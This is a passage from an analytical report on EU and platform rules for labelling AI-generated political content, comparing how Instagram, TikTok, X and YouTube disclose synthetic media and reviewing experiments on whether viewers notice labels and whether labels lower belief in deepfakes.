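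The Commission had the icons tested with users before finalising them. Dignited reports that the tests took place across EU member states and assessed how noticeable and clear the icons were. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* that people recognised the basic icon better when it came with a text label such as "modified". PPC Land reports that adding text improved performance on every measure.

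This result is plausible, since two letters leave viewers to guess what AI did. It also shows a weakness in the Code, which requires the letters but makes the explanatory words optional, so a signatory can comply fully while using the version that performed worse. The test compared versions of an icon with each other, so the improvement does not show that most people would notice either version while scrolling through a busy feed.

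### Four platforms' rules in August 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the policy pages and interfaces of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in early August 2026, and catalogued their labels later that month. All four platforms had a disclosure tool and added some labels automatically. Their rules and labels differed in most other respects.

| Platform | Who must disclose | Media covered by the rule | Where the label appears | Does it show who applied it? |
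|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | People who post realistic content that they generated or altered digitally | Video and audio, but not images | Some on the post, some only in the description | Yes, in the description |
| TikTok | People who post realistic scenes or people that are AI-generated or significantly edited | No visual medium excluded | On the post | Yes, in the label itself |
| X | Nobody | None | On the post | No |
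| YouTube | People who use AI to generate or meaningfully alter photorealistic content | Video | Some on the video, some only in the description | No, though the description sometimes names the source of the signal |

The three platforms with a disclosure rule, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, base it on whether content looks or sounds real, whereas the Commission's test is whether it would deceive someone. The two tests usually give the same result. For example, the fake speech needs a creator-applied label on all three platforms, and the cartoon doesn't need one anywhere.

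Realism is also the easier test to apply before posting, because it doesn't require thinking about the audience. But it can cover content that the law does not. The Commission does not regard a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie as a deepfake, but YouTube's rule could cover that background. For elections, this broader coverage matters less than the cases where platforms require too little disclosure.

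Instagram's exclusion of images is the clearest of these. Creators there must label a three-second fake video of the candidate taking the envelope, but not a fake photograph of the same scene. The election guidelines and the July criteria both cover images. The exclusion appears to be deliberate. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, quotes a help page on which Meta, Instagram's owner, tells users that they need not label AI images but that its systems will label those they detect. For still images, Instagram therefore relies on detection, which often depends on a provenance signal that a screenshot can destroy.

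X doesn't require creators to disclose synthetic media. It bans certain categories of synthetic and manipulated media, but someone who posts a permitted fake without using the disclosure tool breaks no labelling rule. The election guidelines don't ask platforms to make ordinary users disclose either, so the other three platforms do more on this point than the Commission recommends.

Some platform rules may also miss fakes edited by hand. If someone added the envelope in Photoshop without AI, Instagram's rule would still apply, because it covers any digital alteration. TikTok's reference to "significantly edited" content probably covers it too. YouTube's current wording, as quoted by Rijsbosch and colleagues, mentions only AI. Gao and colleagues recorded a broader YouTube statement in 2025 that covered realistic content made with "altered or synthetic media, including generative AI".

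It is also unclear whether all the platforms' rules cover audio. Instagram's rule explicitly covers realistic-sounding audio. TikTok's refers to "realistic-looking" scenes and people, and YouTube's to "photorealistic" content, so neither phrase clearly covers a cloned voice played over a real photograph of the candidate. YouTube is still the only one of the four with a label specifically for synthetic audio, the notice "Auto-dubbed" in the description. The Code requires signatories to use a spoken disclaimer for audio-only deepfakes, but none of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues catalogued is spoken.

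Platforms word their labels differently. Instagram uses "AI info". TikTok uses "Creator labeled as AI-generated" or "Contains AI-generated media", depending on who applied the label. X uses "Made with AI", or "Made with Grok Imagine" for content from its own generator. YouTube shows "AI" beside an information symbol. These are all process labels, not harm labels. "AI info" is the vaguest, since a viewer has to tap it to learn more.

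Some labels appear only in the description, which takes viewers one or two clicks to reach. For certain content, Instagram puts "Likely made with AI" there, and YouTube does the same with "Made with AI". In the catalogue, platforms rather than creators added all the labels of this kind. A campaign that uses the disclosure tool therefore gets a visible label, while a forger who doesn't disclose may get one that almost nobody sees.

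Instagram and YouTube might defend these less visible notices as caution. The word "likely" suggests that Instagram is less sure of these cases, and a less visible notice does less harm if the detector is wrong about a genuine video. But the Digital Services Act refers to "prominent markings", and it is hard to see how a line inside a collapsed description could qualify.

### How a disclosure works on TikTok

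TikTok's system is useful to follow from start to finish because viewers can tell from a label's wording which route produced it. Suppose a campaign volunteer wants to post the fake speech.

The volunteer first decides whether TikTok's rule applies. It does, because the video is AI-generated and shows a realistic person. According to Gao and colleagues, TikTok defines AI-generated content broadly, as images, video or audio that machine learning has generated or modified.

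The volunteer can then disclose either by applying TikTok's creator label or by adding a clear caption, watermark or sticker, which also satisfies the rule but does not produce the standard label. Two compliant posts can therefore look quite different, and viewers may have to read a caption to learn that a post is synthetic.

TikTok also looks for signs that the user applied one of its own AI effects, and for C2PA metadata from other companies' tools. If it finds either, it can add a label whether or not the volunteer disclosed anything.

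Viewers see "Creator labeled as AI-generated" if the volunteer used the tool, or "Contains AI-generated media" if TikTok applied the label. On a phone, they can tap the label for an explanation, which for TikTok's own label sometimes specifies "AI-modified" or "AI-generated". In a web browser, the label is visible but not clickable.

According to the support pages that Gao and colleagues collected in 2025, the volunteer cannot remove a label that TikTok has added automatically. The researchers found no description of an appeal. If the volunteer says nothing and the file has lost its metadata, neither route produces a label, and someone would have to report the post. TikTok was the only one of the 40 platforms to mention user reports of undisclosed AI content, but it put them in the same category as reports of general misinformation and harmful deepfakes.

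Viewer reports may matter more under the law than these tools suggest. Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act refers to a function that lets "recipients of the service" indicate deepfakes, a term that covers viewers as well as uploaders. Sekwenz (2026) reads the provision this broadly in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, a legal analysis of EU labelling rules, and observes that current systems often focus on the uploader.

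A button that lets viewers report AI content could catch forgeries whose makers would never disclose them. But Sekwenz warns that viewers may be unable to recognise AI content and may misuse the button to make false accusations. During an election, one party's supporters could flag every genuine video of a rival candidate. Viewers' reports would therefore work better if they prompted a moderator to check a post than if they triggered a label automatically.

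### What 40 platforms' policies contain

Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube are among the more active platforms on labelling. Gao and colleagues collected policy, help and news pages from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven of the platforms had explicit rules on AI-generated content, and 18 addressed disclosure or labelling. Fourteen had disclosure rules for users, and 13 said they labelled some content automatically.

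The sample was broad, with art communities and pornography sites alongside Facebook and YouTube, so 18 out of 40 is not the share of election-relevant platforms with labels. Its value is in showing how many different purposes an AI label can serve:

- OnlyFans and Pixabay required disclosure of all AI-generated content.
- Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube required it mainly for realistic content, to prevent deception.
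- DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv required it when AI played a large part in the work, to protect human authors and artists.
- Behance and Flickr only recommended disclosure.

Reddit required labels on political advertisements that contain AI-generated content, which is close to what the Commission recommends for advertising.

Only nine of the platforms defined AI-generated content or related terms, and their definitions conflicted. Pixiv counted only work in which AI did all or most of the production. The envelope video would be AI-generated under TikTok's definition but not under Pixiv's, since a camera recorded almost everything in it. Both definitions are reasonable for their platforms, because an illustrator's customers care who drew the picture, whereas voters want to know whether the candidate took the money.

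Penalties for failing to disclose were rare. Five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube) described sanctions for repeated failures. On most of the others, the harshest consequence was that the platform would add the label itself, which does little to deter someone who wants to avoid one.

Even fewer platforms offered protection against wrong labels. Only Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeal for people whose human-made content had received an AI label. Sekwenz argues that users need such appeals, and an explanation of what the platform identified as generated or manipulated, because an error can lead a platform to demote or remove authentic content. A two-week appeal would be little help to a candidate whose real speech is labelled as AI-generated five days before a vote.

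YouTube has since tried a faster remedy. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that creators can remove labels applied by the internal detection system the platform introduced in May 2026, but not labels based on more reliable signals. A candidate could therefore remove a mistaken label at once, but a forger who had stripped the metadata from a fake could remove a correct one just as quickly. The arrangement makes sense only if YouTube also checks who removes labels and punishes people who abuse the option.

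Policy pages are poor evidence of what platforms do, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025, they counted X among the platforms that described automatic labelling. But a UK Parliamentary briefing of January 2026, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, reported that X had no specific AI-labelling measures apart from Community Notes, its system of user-written notes. By August, X had a disclosure tool and automatic labels. X may have changed its practice, or careful readers may have understood vague pages differently, but the documents alone don't show which.

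Other failures show up only when someone uses the product. An audit in June 2025 found that Instagram's AI labels did not appear on its website, although Rijsbosch and colleagues could see them there by August 2026. Reading the rules on what creators must disclose would not have revealed this. It also can't reveal how many people find the disclosure tool, how many use it honestly, or how often a detector misses a file that still has its metadata. X names no detection method, so outsiders have no stated method to test.

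### The case for and against a uniform interface

The Commission's request for "standard" tools could mean that every platform should offer one or that the tools should work alike. All four platforms now offer a labelling tool, so they meet the request in the first sense, but their tools and labels work differently. The same fake photograph needs a creator-applied label on TikTok but not on Instagram or X. Only tests with users could establish whether the tools are easy to use.

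The strongest argument for a common interface is that it would help viewers. Someone who has worked out what "AI info" means on Instagram must then learn what "Contains AI-generated media" means on TikTok, and few people will make the effort. Campaigns would benefit too, because an agency could follow one procedure for all its posts instead of four.

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that guidance under the Digital Services Act could recommend the EU icon. They also point out that some platforms already have many of the improvements they want. TikTok and X show all their labels directly on the post, and TikTok and Instagram distinguish creator-applied labels from platform-applied ones. A common standard for these features would not require new technology.

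AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has argued against a single standard label, suggesting in a written contribution that audio, text and video may need different designs. This is a good reason not to put the same small icon on everything, but it does not justify Instagram, TikTok and YouTube labelling short vertical videos in three different ways. The Code's placement rules already vary by medium and not by platform.

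A more serious worry is that a successful icon could make unlabelled fakes more convincing. In a second contribution, AlgoSoc warned that people may assume a human made unlabelled content, a problem known as implied authenticity. Uniformity could plausibly make this worse. If voters learn to look for the same mark in the same place, its absence may reassure them more than the absence of four inconsistent labels would. The risk grows with the number of fakes that escape labelling, so the case for uniformity is weaker when detection is poor.

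Because the icon is free to download, anyone could also paste it onto a genuine video of an opponent to make the video look fake. Sekwenz notes that calling authentic political content AI-generated can become a way to deny it, and an official-looking icon would make that claim more persuasive. A label that the platform draws over the video is harder to imitate, especially if tapping it opens an explanation. The Code permits such overlays, and they seem the better choice for social media.

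Requiring a uniform label could also lock in a mediocre design. In user tests, an icon with words did better than the letters alone, but those tests are weak evidence for deciding what hundreds of millions of people should see. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which leaves some room to correct mistakes.

A common minimum standard for labels seems more defensible than an identical interface on every platform. Platforms could all apply the Commission's definition of a deepfake to images, audio and video, put every label on the post itself, add a word or two to the letters "AI", and show who applied the label. They could still choose the colours and the layout of the upload screen. The Code cannot impose this standard on platforms that only carry other people's posts, so the revised election guidelines would be the natural place to set it.

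## Experiments on whether people notice labels

Viewers can see a label placed on a post, but people scrolling through a feed mostly look at faces, pictures and headlines. The Commission wants labels that users recognise easily, and it refers platforms to scientific research for the details. Most of that research concerns political advertising, because in 2018 Facebook began showing who had paid for political posts. Researchers have only recently begun to measure attention to AI labels.

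### Three ways to measure attention

An eye tracker records where on a screen a person is looking, often more than 100 times a second. Researchers draw a box around the label and count a person as having looked at it if their gaze stays inside the box for a minimum time. *Invisible transparency* (Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2023), a study of political advertisements on Facebook, set that minimum at 80 milliseconds. This is long enough to show that the person's eyes reached the label, but probably too short for them to read several words.

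Eye trackers also measure gaze position imprecisely. Jost and colleagues kept participants whose measured gaze was off by up to one degree. At their distance from the monitor, that is about a centimetre, more than the height of a line of small type. Someone reading the account name could therefore be recorded as looking at the label beneath it. The average error was smaller, about half a centimetre.

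Recall questions are cheaper and work on any device. After people have seen a post, researchers ask whether it had a label. The answers measure memory, so they miss people who read the label and forgot it. They also count people who say yes only because the question suggests there was a label. In the experiment that the Commission cites in its guidelines, described below, 24 people in the group without a label reported seeing one. That was roughly 18 per cent of the group, if the eight groups were about the same size. If people who miss a real label say yes at the same rate, then when half of a group say yes, only about 39 per cent of the group noticed the label.

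A third approach is to build an imitation feed and record how long people stay on each post, whether they tap the label and whether they share. This comes closest to a platform's own tests, but behaviour is only an indirect sign of attention. Someone may read a label without slowing down, or stop because the picture is striking. People in a laboratory also tend to browse carefully. Jost and colleagues' participants spent an average of 90 seconds on seven posts, nearly 13 seconds each.

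*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of labelled faces, raises another problem with asking people afterwards. Their answers cannot show whether a label changed what they saw or what they were willing to say. Combining methods helps, and the best evidence on political advertising comes from a study that did so.

### Looking and remembering in a Facebook feed

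A political advertising disclosure tells viewers that someone paid for a post, and sometimes who paid. Binford, Wojdynski and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 120 people as they viewed three versions of Facebook's disclosure. People looked at the newer wording, which named the payer in a few plain words, but it did not help them understand who had paid.

Jost and colleagues showed 177 German students an imitation Facebook feed with six ordinary posts and one sponsored party advertisement, and told them to browse as usual. They tracked the students' eye movements and afterwards asked them how many of the posts had been sponsored.

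| Disclosure on the advertisement | Looked at it | Answered correctly | Answered correctly, among those who looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored", in small type under the party's name | 36% | 10% | 5% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by [party]", in the same place | 41% | 18% | 19% |
| The same words in a blue frame around the post | 43% | 49% | 73% |

Most people never looked at the disclosure, whichever version they were shown. But the frame made a large difference to memory, and its advantage over the second version was probably not due to chance.

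The percentages correspond to groups of 103, 39 and 35 people. In the first group, only two of the 37 people who looked at the word "Sponsored" answered the recall question correctly, compared with eight of the 66 who never looked. Looking at the word didn't help, even though those who looked spent more than a second on it on average, easily long enough to read it. They had probably learned to treat it as a routine part of the page.

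In the group with the blue frame, six of the 20 people who never looked at the words still answered correctly. Some may have guessed or worked out the answer from the advertisement's content. Others may have seen the frame without looking directly at the text, which an eye tracker would not detect.

Jost and colleagues concluded that prominence did not increase visual attention, but their evidence is weak. The groups were so small that the share of people who look at the frame could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points lower than for the oldest version to 26 points higher. The participants were also students with an average age of 22, and the researchers tested the oldest version several months before the other two.

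In most other recall studies, people did not remember small text disclosures. Jansen and Krämer (2023), in *Empty Transparency?*, showed 227 German Facebook users an advertisement with either no disclosure, a "sponsored" label or a notice that the advertiser had targeted them based on their online behaviour. Most did not recall the disclosure. But Jost and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 68 per cent of participants remembered a "sponsored" notice on a post. Rates for the same word can therefore differ widely, and a platform that reports a single noticing rate should also report the question it asked.

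In *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels*, Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021) tested a much wider range of designs. They showed 2,424 people a Dutch trade union's video advertisement with one of 17 labels or none. Most people missed most of the text labels, even though these appeared for ten seconds in large white letters on a black background. The exceptions included two labels that needed two screens of text because the proposed laws they were based on required so much information. A slight majority also noticed a dial showing how narrowly the advertiser had targeted the video, and people noticed traffic lights more often than most text labels.

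In that experiment, people who did not notice a disclosure rated the message and the advertiser much as the control group did. Those who noticed one had a better understanding of what the advertiser wanted. The label may not explain this difference, because attentive people may be better at both noticing labels and understanding advertisements.

### The experiment that the Commission cites

Footnote 31 of the Commission's guidelines cites a paper on the traffic lights in that experiment, *The effect of traffic light veracity labels on perceptions of political advertising* (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected their data in October 2019 through a Dutch research company. They recruited 1,550 people and excluded 496, mostly for rushing through the survey or not watching the whole video, which left 1,054.

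Everyone saw the same 46-second video calling for a higher minimum wage. The researchers removed references to the union that had paid for it, and randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of seven labels:

- a red light with the text "this message contains false information", before the video;
- an orange light with text describing the information as partly false, before the video;
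- a green light with text stating that there was no false information, before the video;
- the same three lights and texts in the top right corner as the video began;
- a text notice before the video that nobody had yet checked its accuracy.

Each traffic light appeared for ten seconds. Participants then rated the credibility of the message on eight items and the credibility of its source on 11, using seven-point scales.

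Only the red and orange lights shown during the video had a significant effect. The red light lowered message credibility by 0.41 points and the orange light by 0.69. These reductions are about 0.27 and 0.45 standard deviations, a modest and a moderate effect. The orange light also lowered source credibility by 0.60 points, while the red light had no significant effect on it.

Surprisingly, the "partly false" label did more damage than the "false" label. The margins of error largely overlap, so this may be chance. Or perhaps viewers doubted that a simple appeal for higher wages could be entirely false, and found the milder label more believable.

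More people noticed the labels shown before the video, yet none of those labels significantly changed credibility. Dobber and colleagues suggest that people may have resisted a full-screen warning because it felt too directive. They also suggest that people mistook it for an advertisement and paid it little attention. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that more people remembered the earlier labels, unless they noticed a label without taking in what it meant.

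The researchers compared each label with the control group but did not compare the early labels with the later ones. One label's effect can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two effects do not differ reliably. So the experiment gives reason to doubt labels that appear only before a video, but it doesn't prove that labels during the video work better.

Many people who were shown the green light reported seeing no label, 46 per cent when it appeared before the video and 65 per cent when it appeared during it. However, they were asked whether they had seen a warning with information about false information, and someone who had read that the message contained no false information could reasonably answer no. Dobber and colleagues acknowledge that the question was probably too confusing. They also suggest that people spend little effort on a label that signals no problem.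 If so, people may also overlook labels that mark content as authentic.

### What the traffic lights can tell designers of deepfake labels

The red light was a verdict on the message, whereas an AI label only describes how someone made it. Between about half and 70 per cent of the traffic lights' effect on message credibility came from people becoming more likely to think that the video was fake or contained false information. A "Made with AI" label might produce the same suspicion, or viewers might take it to mean that someone had used AI to tidy up the sound. The size of the traffic-light effect is therefore a poor guide to how large an AI label's effect would be.

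The video was not false, and most Dutch people supported a higher minimum wage. A deepfake of a party leader would be a different test, because some viewers would want to believe it and others would want to dismiss it. Dobber and colleagues doubt that their labels would work as well against deliberate falsehoods on divisive subjects.

Because the video was genuine, the experiment accidentally measured the harm from a mistaken label. A wrong red or orange light made a legitimate political message less credible. This harm is at least as relevant as the effect on forgeries when a platform decides how sensitive its deepfake detector should be, although wrongly labelling a video as AI-generated might do less damage than wrongly labelling it as false.

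The experiment also shows a weakness in the Commission's request for labels that are "easily recognised". A platform that tested only whether people noticed these seven labels would have chosen to show them before the video, where they had no detectable effect on credibility. Platforms also need to test whether labels affect credibility.

Dobber and colleagues argued that lawmakers should base the position and timing of labels on further research rather than leave them to platforms, but the Commission did not follow this recommendation.

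### What people take an AI label to mean

The largest comparison of AI label designs is more about whether people understand labels than whether they notice them. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten designs on 911 people in August 2024. Each person saw eight images in frames that imitated Facebook or Instagram posts. Four images were real, and the rest were deepfakes or images that AI had generated or edited. Half of the eight were political and the others were entertainment. The control group saw no labels, while every other group saw one design on all eight images, including the real ones.

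The researchers excluded people who answered a question about the label's content incorrectly, so the experiment cannot provide a noticing rate. It does show how much the setting matters. The researchers dropped only 89 of the 1,000 responses, for this and other reasons, so nearly everyone who studies a still image and answers questions about it can apparently report what its label was about. In Jost and colleagues' scrolling feed, at most half of participants could remember a disclosure.

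Every label design made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or altered the images. The two designs with the largest effect used the words "Made with AI", one at the bottom of the image and the other at the top with a diamond icon. Average belief for these two was 3.50 and 3.46 on a five-point scale. Even people who knew what the label was about were only moderately convinced, which was sensible because half of the images were real.

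The word "Deepfake" did worse, even in red with a warning symbol. Participants found it ambiguous, and some pointed out that a person could make a deepfake without AI. Others thought the red label looked fake. Colour, symbol and wording changed together in these designs, so the red may not explain the worse result. The choice of design explained only about 0.6 per cent of the variation in people's belief, so the ranking is a weak basis for choosing a label.

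A design modelled on Content Credentials, a scheme for showing a file's history, had the opposite result. It listed details of how someone had made the image. People trusted it more than any other label, with an average of 3.44 out of five, but it was among the weaker designs at conveying that AI was involved. A platform that asked users only which label they trusted would therefore have picked one that was weak at its main purpose. Participants complained that there was too much to read and that the "CR" symbol meant nothing to them.

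Earlier research on wording helps explain these results. According to Gamage and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues found that people most consistently connected "AI-generated" with content made by AI, but that "Manipulated" and "Not real" were better signals of misleading content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, reports from the same research that people took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. A short label about how content was made therefore conveys something different from one about whether it is harmful, and the evidence gives no reason to expect one phrase to convey both.

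Understanding also depends on what people already believe about platforms. *AI generated or AI modified* (2025) reports on focus groups with 14 people, whose reactions to AI labels varied with their ideas about how social media algorithms work. One user may see a label as neutral information, while another may see it as a sign that the platform disapproves of the post. A test that measures only whether people saw the letters "AI" would miss this difference.

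Partial edits are especially hard to convey. Participants in Gamage and colleagues' study wanted to know whether AI had created an image or altered it, and which part. Instagram's "AI info" label shows neither at a glance. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built a system that shows viewers which regions of an image AI changed, how and for what purpose. The 15 viewers who tried it on posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran reported becoming more aware of partial editing. But they had volunteered to assess nine posts carefully, so the study shows what people can do with detailed information when they are examining it, which differs considerably from what they do while scrolling.

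### Position, size, timing and detail

Position mattered less in the AI label experiments than might be expected. Gamage and colleagues' two best designs used the same words at opposite ends of the image and did almost equally well. But those tests used still images and attentive viewers, and position may matter more in a fast video feed. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) observed sighted and blind people exploring AI content on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram without prompting. One participant said a title mentioning AI was impossible to avoid. Another was so absorbed in a video that they checked the surrounding information only after it ended, so a label beside the account name would have come too late to affect how they watched it.

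The best evidence on size is still the blue frame in Jost and colleagues' experiment, because none of the AI label studies changed size alone. Many of Gamage and colleagues' participants asked for smaller labels that leave the picture clear, but Jost and colleagues' participants forgot small, discreet labels. The trade-off may be smaller than this suggests, since people did not rate the framed advertisement as significantly more intrusive than the others, perhaps because the frame surrounded the post without covering it.

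Studies of when to show a label have produced contradictory results. Dobber and colleagues found significant effects only for labels shown during a video. They cite earlier studies of children in which sponsorship notices attracted more attention when shown before a video. They also cite two studies of adults. In one, notices shown before or during the content helped people recognise sponsorship, but notices shown afterwards did not. In the other, notices shown beforehand affected only what people remembered, while corrections shown afterwards affected both memory and attitudes. In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they viewed image and video advertisements with AI labels shown before, during or after them. People looked at the labels early and paid less attention to the persuasive parts of the advertisement, and these effects were stronger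 when the label was shown beforehand.

This is the opposite of the Dutch result, but *The Cost of Transparency* is early-stage research on commercial advertising and measures different things. A full-screen notice may affect where people look next without affecting whether they believe a political claim. Given these mixed results, a cautious platform would probably show the label throughout the video, because viewers who swipe away early would miss a label shown only at the end. None of these experiments compared a label that fades after a few seconds with one that stays throughout, which is the choice platforms face.

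More detailed labels do not reliably attract more attention. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, are among the few to have measured gaze on the AI label itself. They showed 60 secondary school pupils in Henan, China, a series of posts on a monitor. One group saw news images with the label "Image is AI-generated", another saw a longer label explaining that the AI had learned from many images and urging them to judge carefully, and a third saw no labels.

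People looked longer at the short label than at the detailed one. But Chen and colleagues divided viewing time by the area of each part of the screen, so if the longer label took up more space, someone could spend more total time reading it and it would still score lower. The detailed label also added a caution, so length was not the only difference. The result was reversed when the pupils read replies from AI accounts, and those who could open a detailed explanation looked longer at the basic label too.

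In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) placed AI disclosures above news articles and told 40 people to read the disclosures first. Six of them (15 per cent) still reported that they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The participants were in a quiet laboratory and had been explicitly told to read the disclosures, so at least as large a share of people would probably miss a similar line in a busy feed.

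Among the remaining 34, a one-line disclosure led to longer looks and more eye movements than a detailed one. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice leaves readers with an unanswered question, so they search the article for clues. But the researchers measured gaze over the whole page, so they cannot say how long anyone looked at the disclosure. In *AI Disclosure in Advertising*, Yoo and Park (2026) found that an AI disclosure on Instagram-style advertisements moved people's gaze from the model's face to the product. If a label on a deepfake of a politician had a similar effect, viewers might study the face less and possibly miss visible flaws, but none of these studies tested that.

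There is less evidence on icons and colour. Dobber and colleagues' traffic lights attracted more notice than most text labels, but they also came with alarming words. Gamage and colleagues' diamond icon made no obvious difference once the words "Made with AI" were present. Adding words to the EU icon helped in the Commission's own tests. These results support using an explicit phrase, with an icon or colour to help people find it.

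### Phones, moving feeds and European languages

People in Europe will mostly see deepfake labels on phones, in their own languages and in feeds full of video, but the experiments were done in rather different settings.

| Experiment | Type of label | What people saw | Participants | How researchers measured noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jost and colleagues | Advertising disclosure | Scrolling feed on a monitor | German students | Gaze and recall |
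| Dobber and colleagues (2023) | Veracity label | One video, online | Dutch panel | Recall |
| Gamage and colleagues | AI label | Still images, online | Paid online participants | They did not |
| Chen and colleagues | AI label | Posts on a monitor | Chinese pupils | Gaze |
| Prajod and colleagues | AI disclosure on news | Articles on a computer | Staff and students at a Dutch institute | Interviews, and gaze over the whole page |

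Only one of these experiments both used a scrolling feed and measured whether participants noticed labels, and it did not test AI labels. Its posts also did not move by themselves, so participants could take as long as they liked. In a feed of short videos, a label competes for attention with movement, sound, captions and buttons, and viewers can swipe to the next video at any time. Dobber and colleagues excluded people who did not watch to the end, but those people would be an ordinary part of the audience on TikTok.

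Eye tracking is also harder on phones. At a viewing distance of 30 centimetres, an error of one degree is about half a centimetre on the screen, which could cover both the account name and the label below it. Asking people whether they remember seeing a label would avoid this problem. A platform could ask a random sample of users who had scrolled past a labelled video, and also ask users who had seen the same video without a label, to find out how many say yes when there was no label.

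Experiments in European languages tend to cover one country at a time. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested AI labels in German on 877 Instagram users, but it measured whether people believed the pictured events had happened, not whether they noticed the labels. The Commission's tests of the EU icon covered several member states but compared versions of the icon only with each other.

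Language could matter even for a two-letter label. The usual abbreviation for artificial intelligence is "KI" in German and "IA" in French and Spanish, while the standard EU icon uses "AI". Many Europeans will know the English abbreviation, but a platform can't assume that older voters in every country do, and a test in English would not reveal the problem.

The AI label experiments also cannot show whether people stop responding to labels they see repeatedly, because participants saw only a dozen or so items in one sitting. *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that constant exposure will have this effect, including during an election, when the labels matter most. Jost and colleagues' finding that participants looked at "Sponsored" but did not remember it is consistent with that argument. A label could become less effective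 between its first week and polling day, so a platform would need to repeat its test with the same users over several months.

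## Experiments on whether labels change belief and sharing

A viewer who notices and understands an AI label may still believe and share the post. Most researchers who have compared posts with and without labels have found that labels slightly lower belief in misleading AI images. Labels can also change how people judge true claims and unlabelled posts, and those side effects matter as much for an election.

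### Process labels and harm labels

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared process labels with harm labels in two experiments on 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. The researchers used 14 such posts in October 2023 and 29 in December. The label was a small banner under the image, and a control group saw the post without it. People rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's main claim.

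The table gives the fall in belief in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. If answers follow a bell curve, the last column shows where the average person who saw the label would rank among 100 people who saw no label, counting from the least convinced. If the label had no effect, that person would rank 50th.

| Label | Experiment | Fall in belief (standard deviations) | Rank among 100 |
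|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | October | 0.14 | 44th |
| "False" | October | 0.23 | 41st |
| "Manipulated" | October | 0.27 | 39th |
| Digitally altered, and could mislead people | December | 0.28 | 39th |
| Generated with AI, and could mislead people | December | 0.34 | 37th |

Every label lowered belief. In October, "Manipulated" lowered it more than "AI-generated" did, and the difference was probably not due to chance. The advantage of "False" was less certain. Process labels did better in the December experiment. The averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report imply that the AI statement alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations, and the warning alone by about 0.21. Using both lowered belief more than using either alone, but by less than the sum of the two effects.

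Pawelczyk and colleagues found even less difference between the two kinds of label in their experiment on 877 German Instagram users. Participants judged whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Six of the images were AI-generated or AI-altered, and the labelled groups saw labels on three of those six. "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28. However, the text under "Misleading" also identified the media as AI-generated, so the experiment compared a process label with a combined one, and the extra warning made no measurable difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful and pay little attention to its content.

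In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on sharing, liking or commenting. It lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December, but neither result was distinguishable from zero. The three October labels that did not mention AI did reduce sharing and liking. Forgetting can't explain the AI label's weak result, because people answered the sharing question straight after seeing the post. More likely, people share posts because they are funny, annoying or useful to their side, as well as because they are true.

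This may be the ideal result for a platform that wants to inform people without suppressing posts, but it is discouraging for one that wants to stop a forged confession from spreading, because most platforms use plain AI wording. Wittenberg later took a job at Meta, and two other researchers have had funding from Google or Meta, but the team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data.

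*It Works When It Works* (2025), by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, reports two online experiments in which labels on political images did not change whether people thought the content was true or wanted to engage with it. The labels did convince people that humans had played less part in making the images, even when the images were not AI-generated. The type of post may partly explain why studies disagree about belief. If a fabricated photograph is the only evidence that an arrest happened, learning that it is synthetic should remove the reason to believe the claim. A label should matter less when an AI picture only illustrates a claim that people have other reasons to believe.

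### Deepfake videos that still influence people who were warned

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested the harder case of viewers who know a video is fake. They made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before.

In their first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admits to taking a bribe. The researchers had replaced the actor's face with someone else's. Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others got no warning. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely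 not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and explained their answer.

The second experiment, with 275 people, had the fullest design:

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10.4% |

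The confession raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with a specific one. The specific warning therefore removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's influence, which is a large effect by the standards of this research. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so this percentage is rough.

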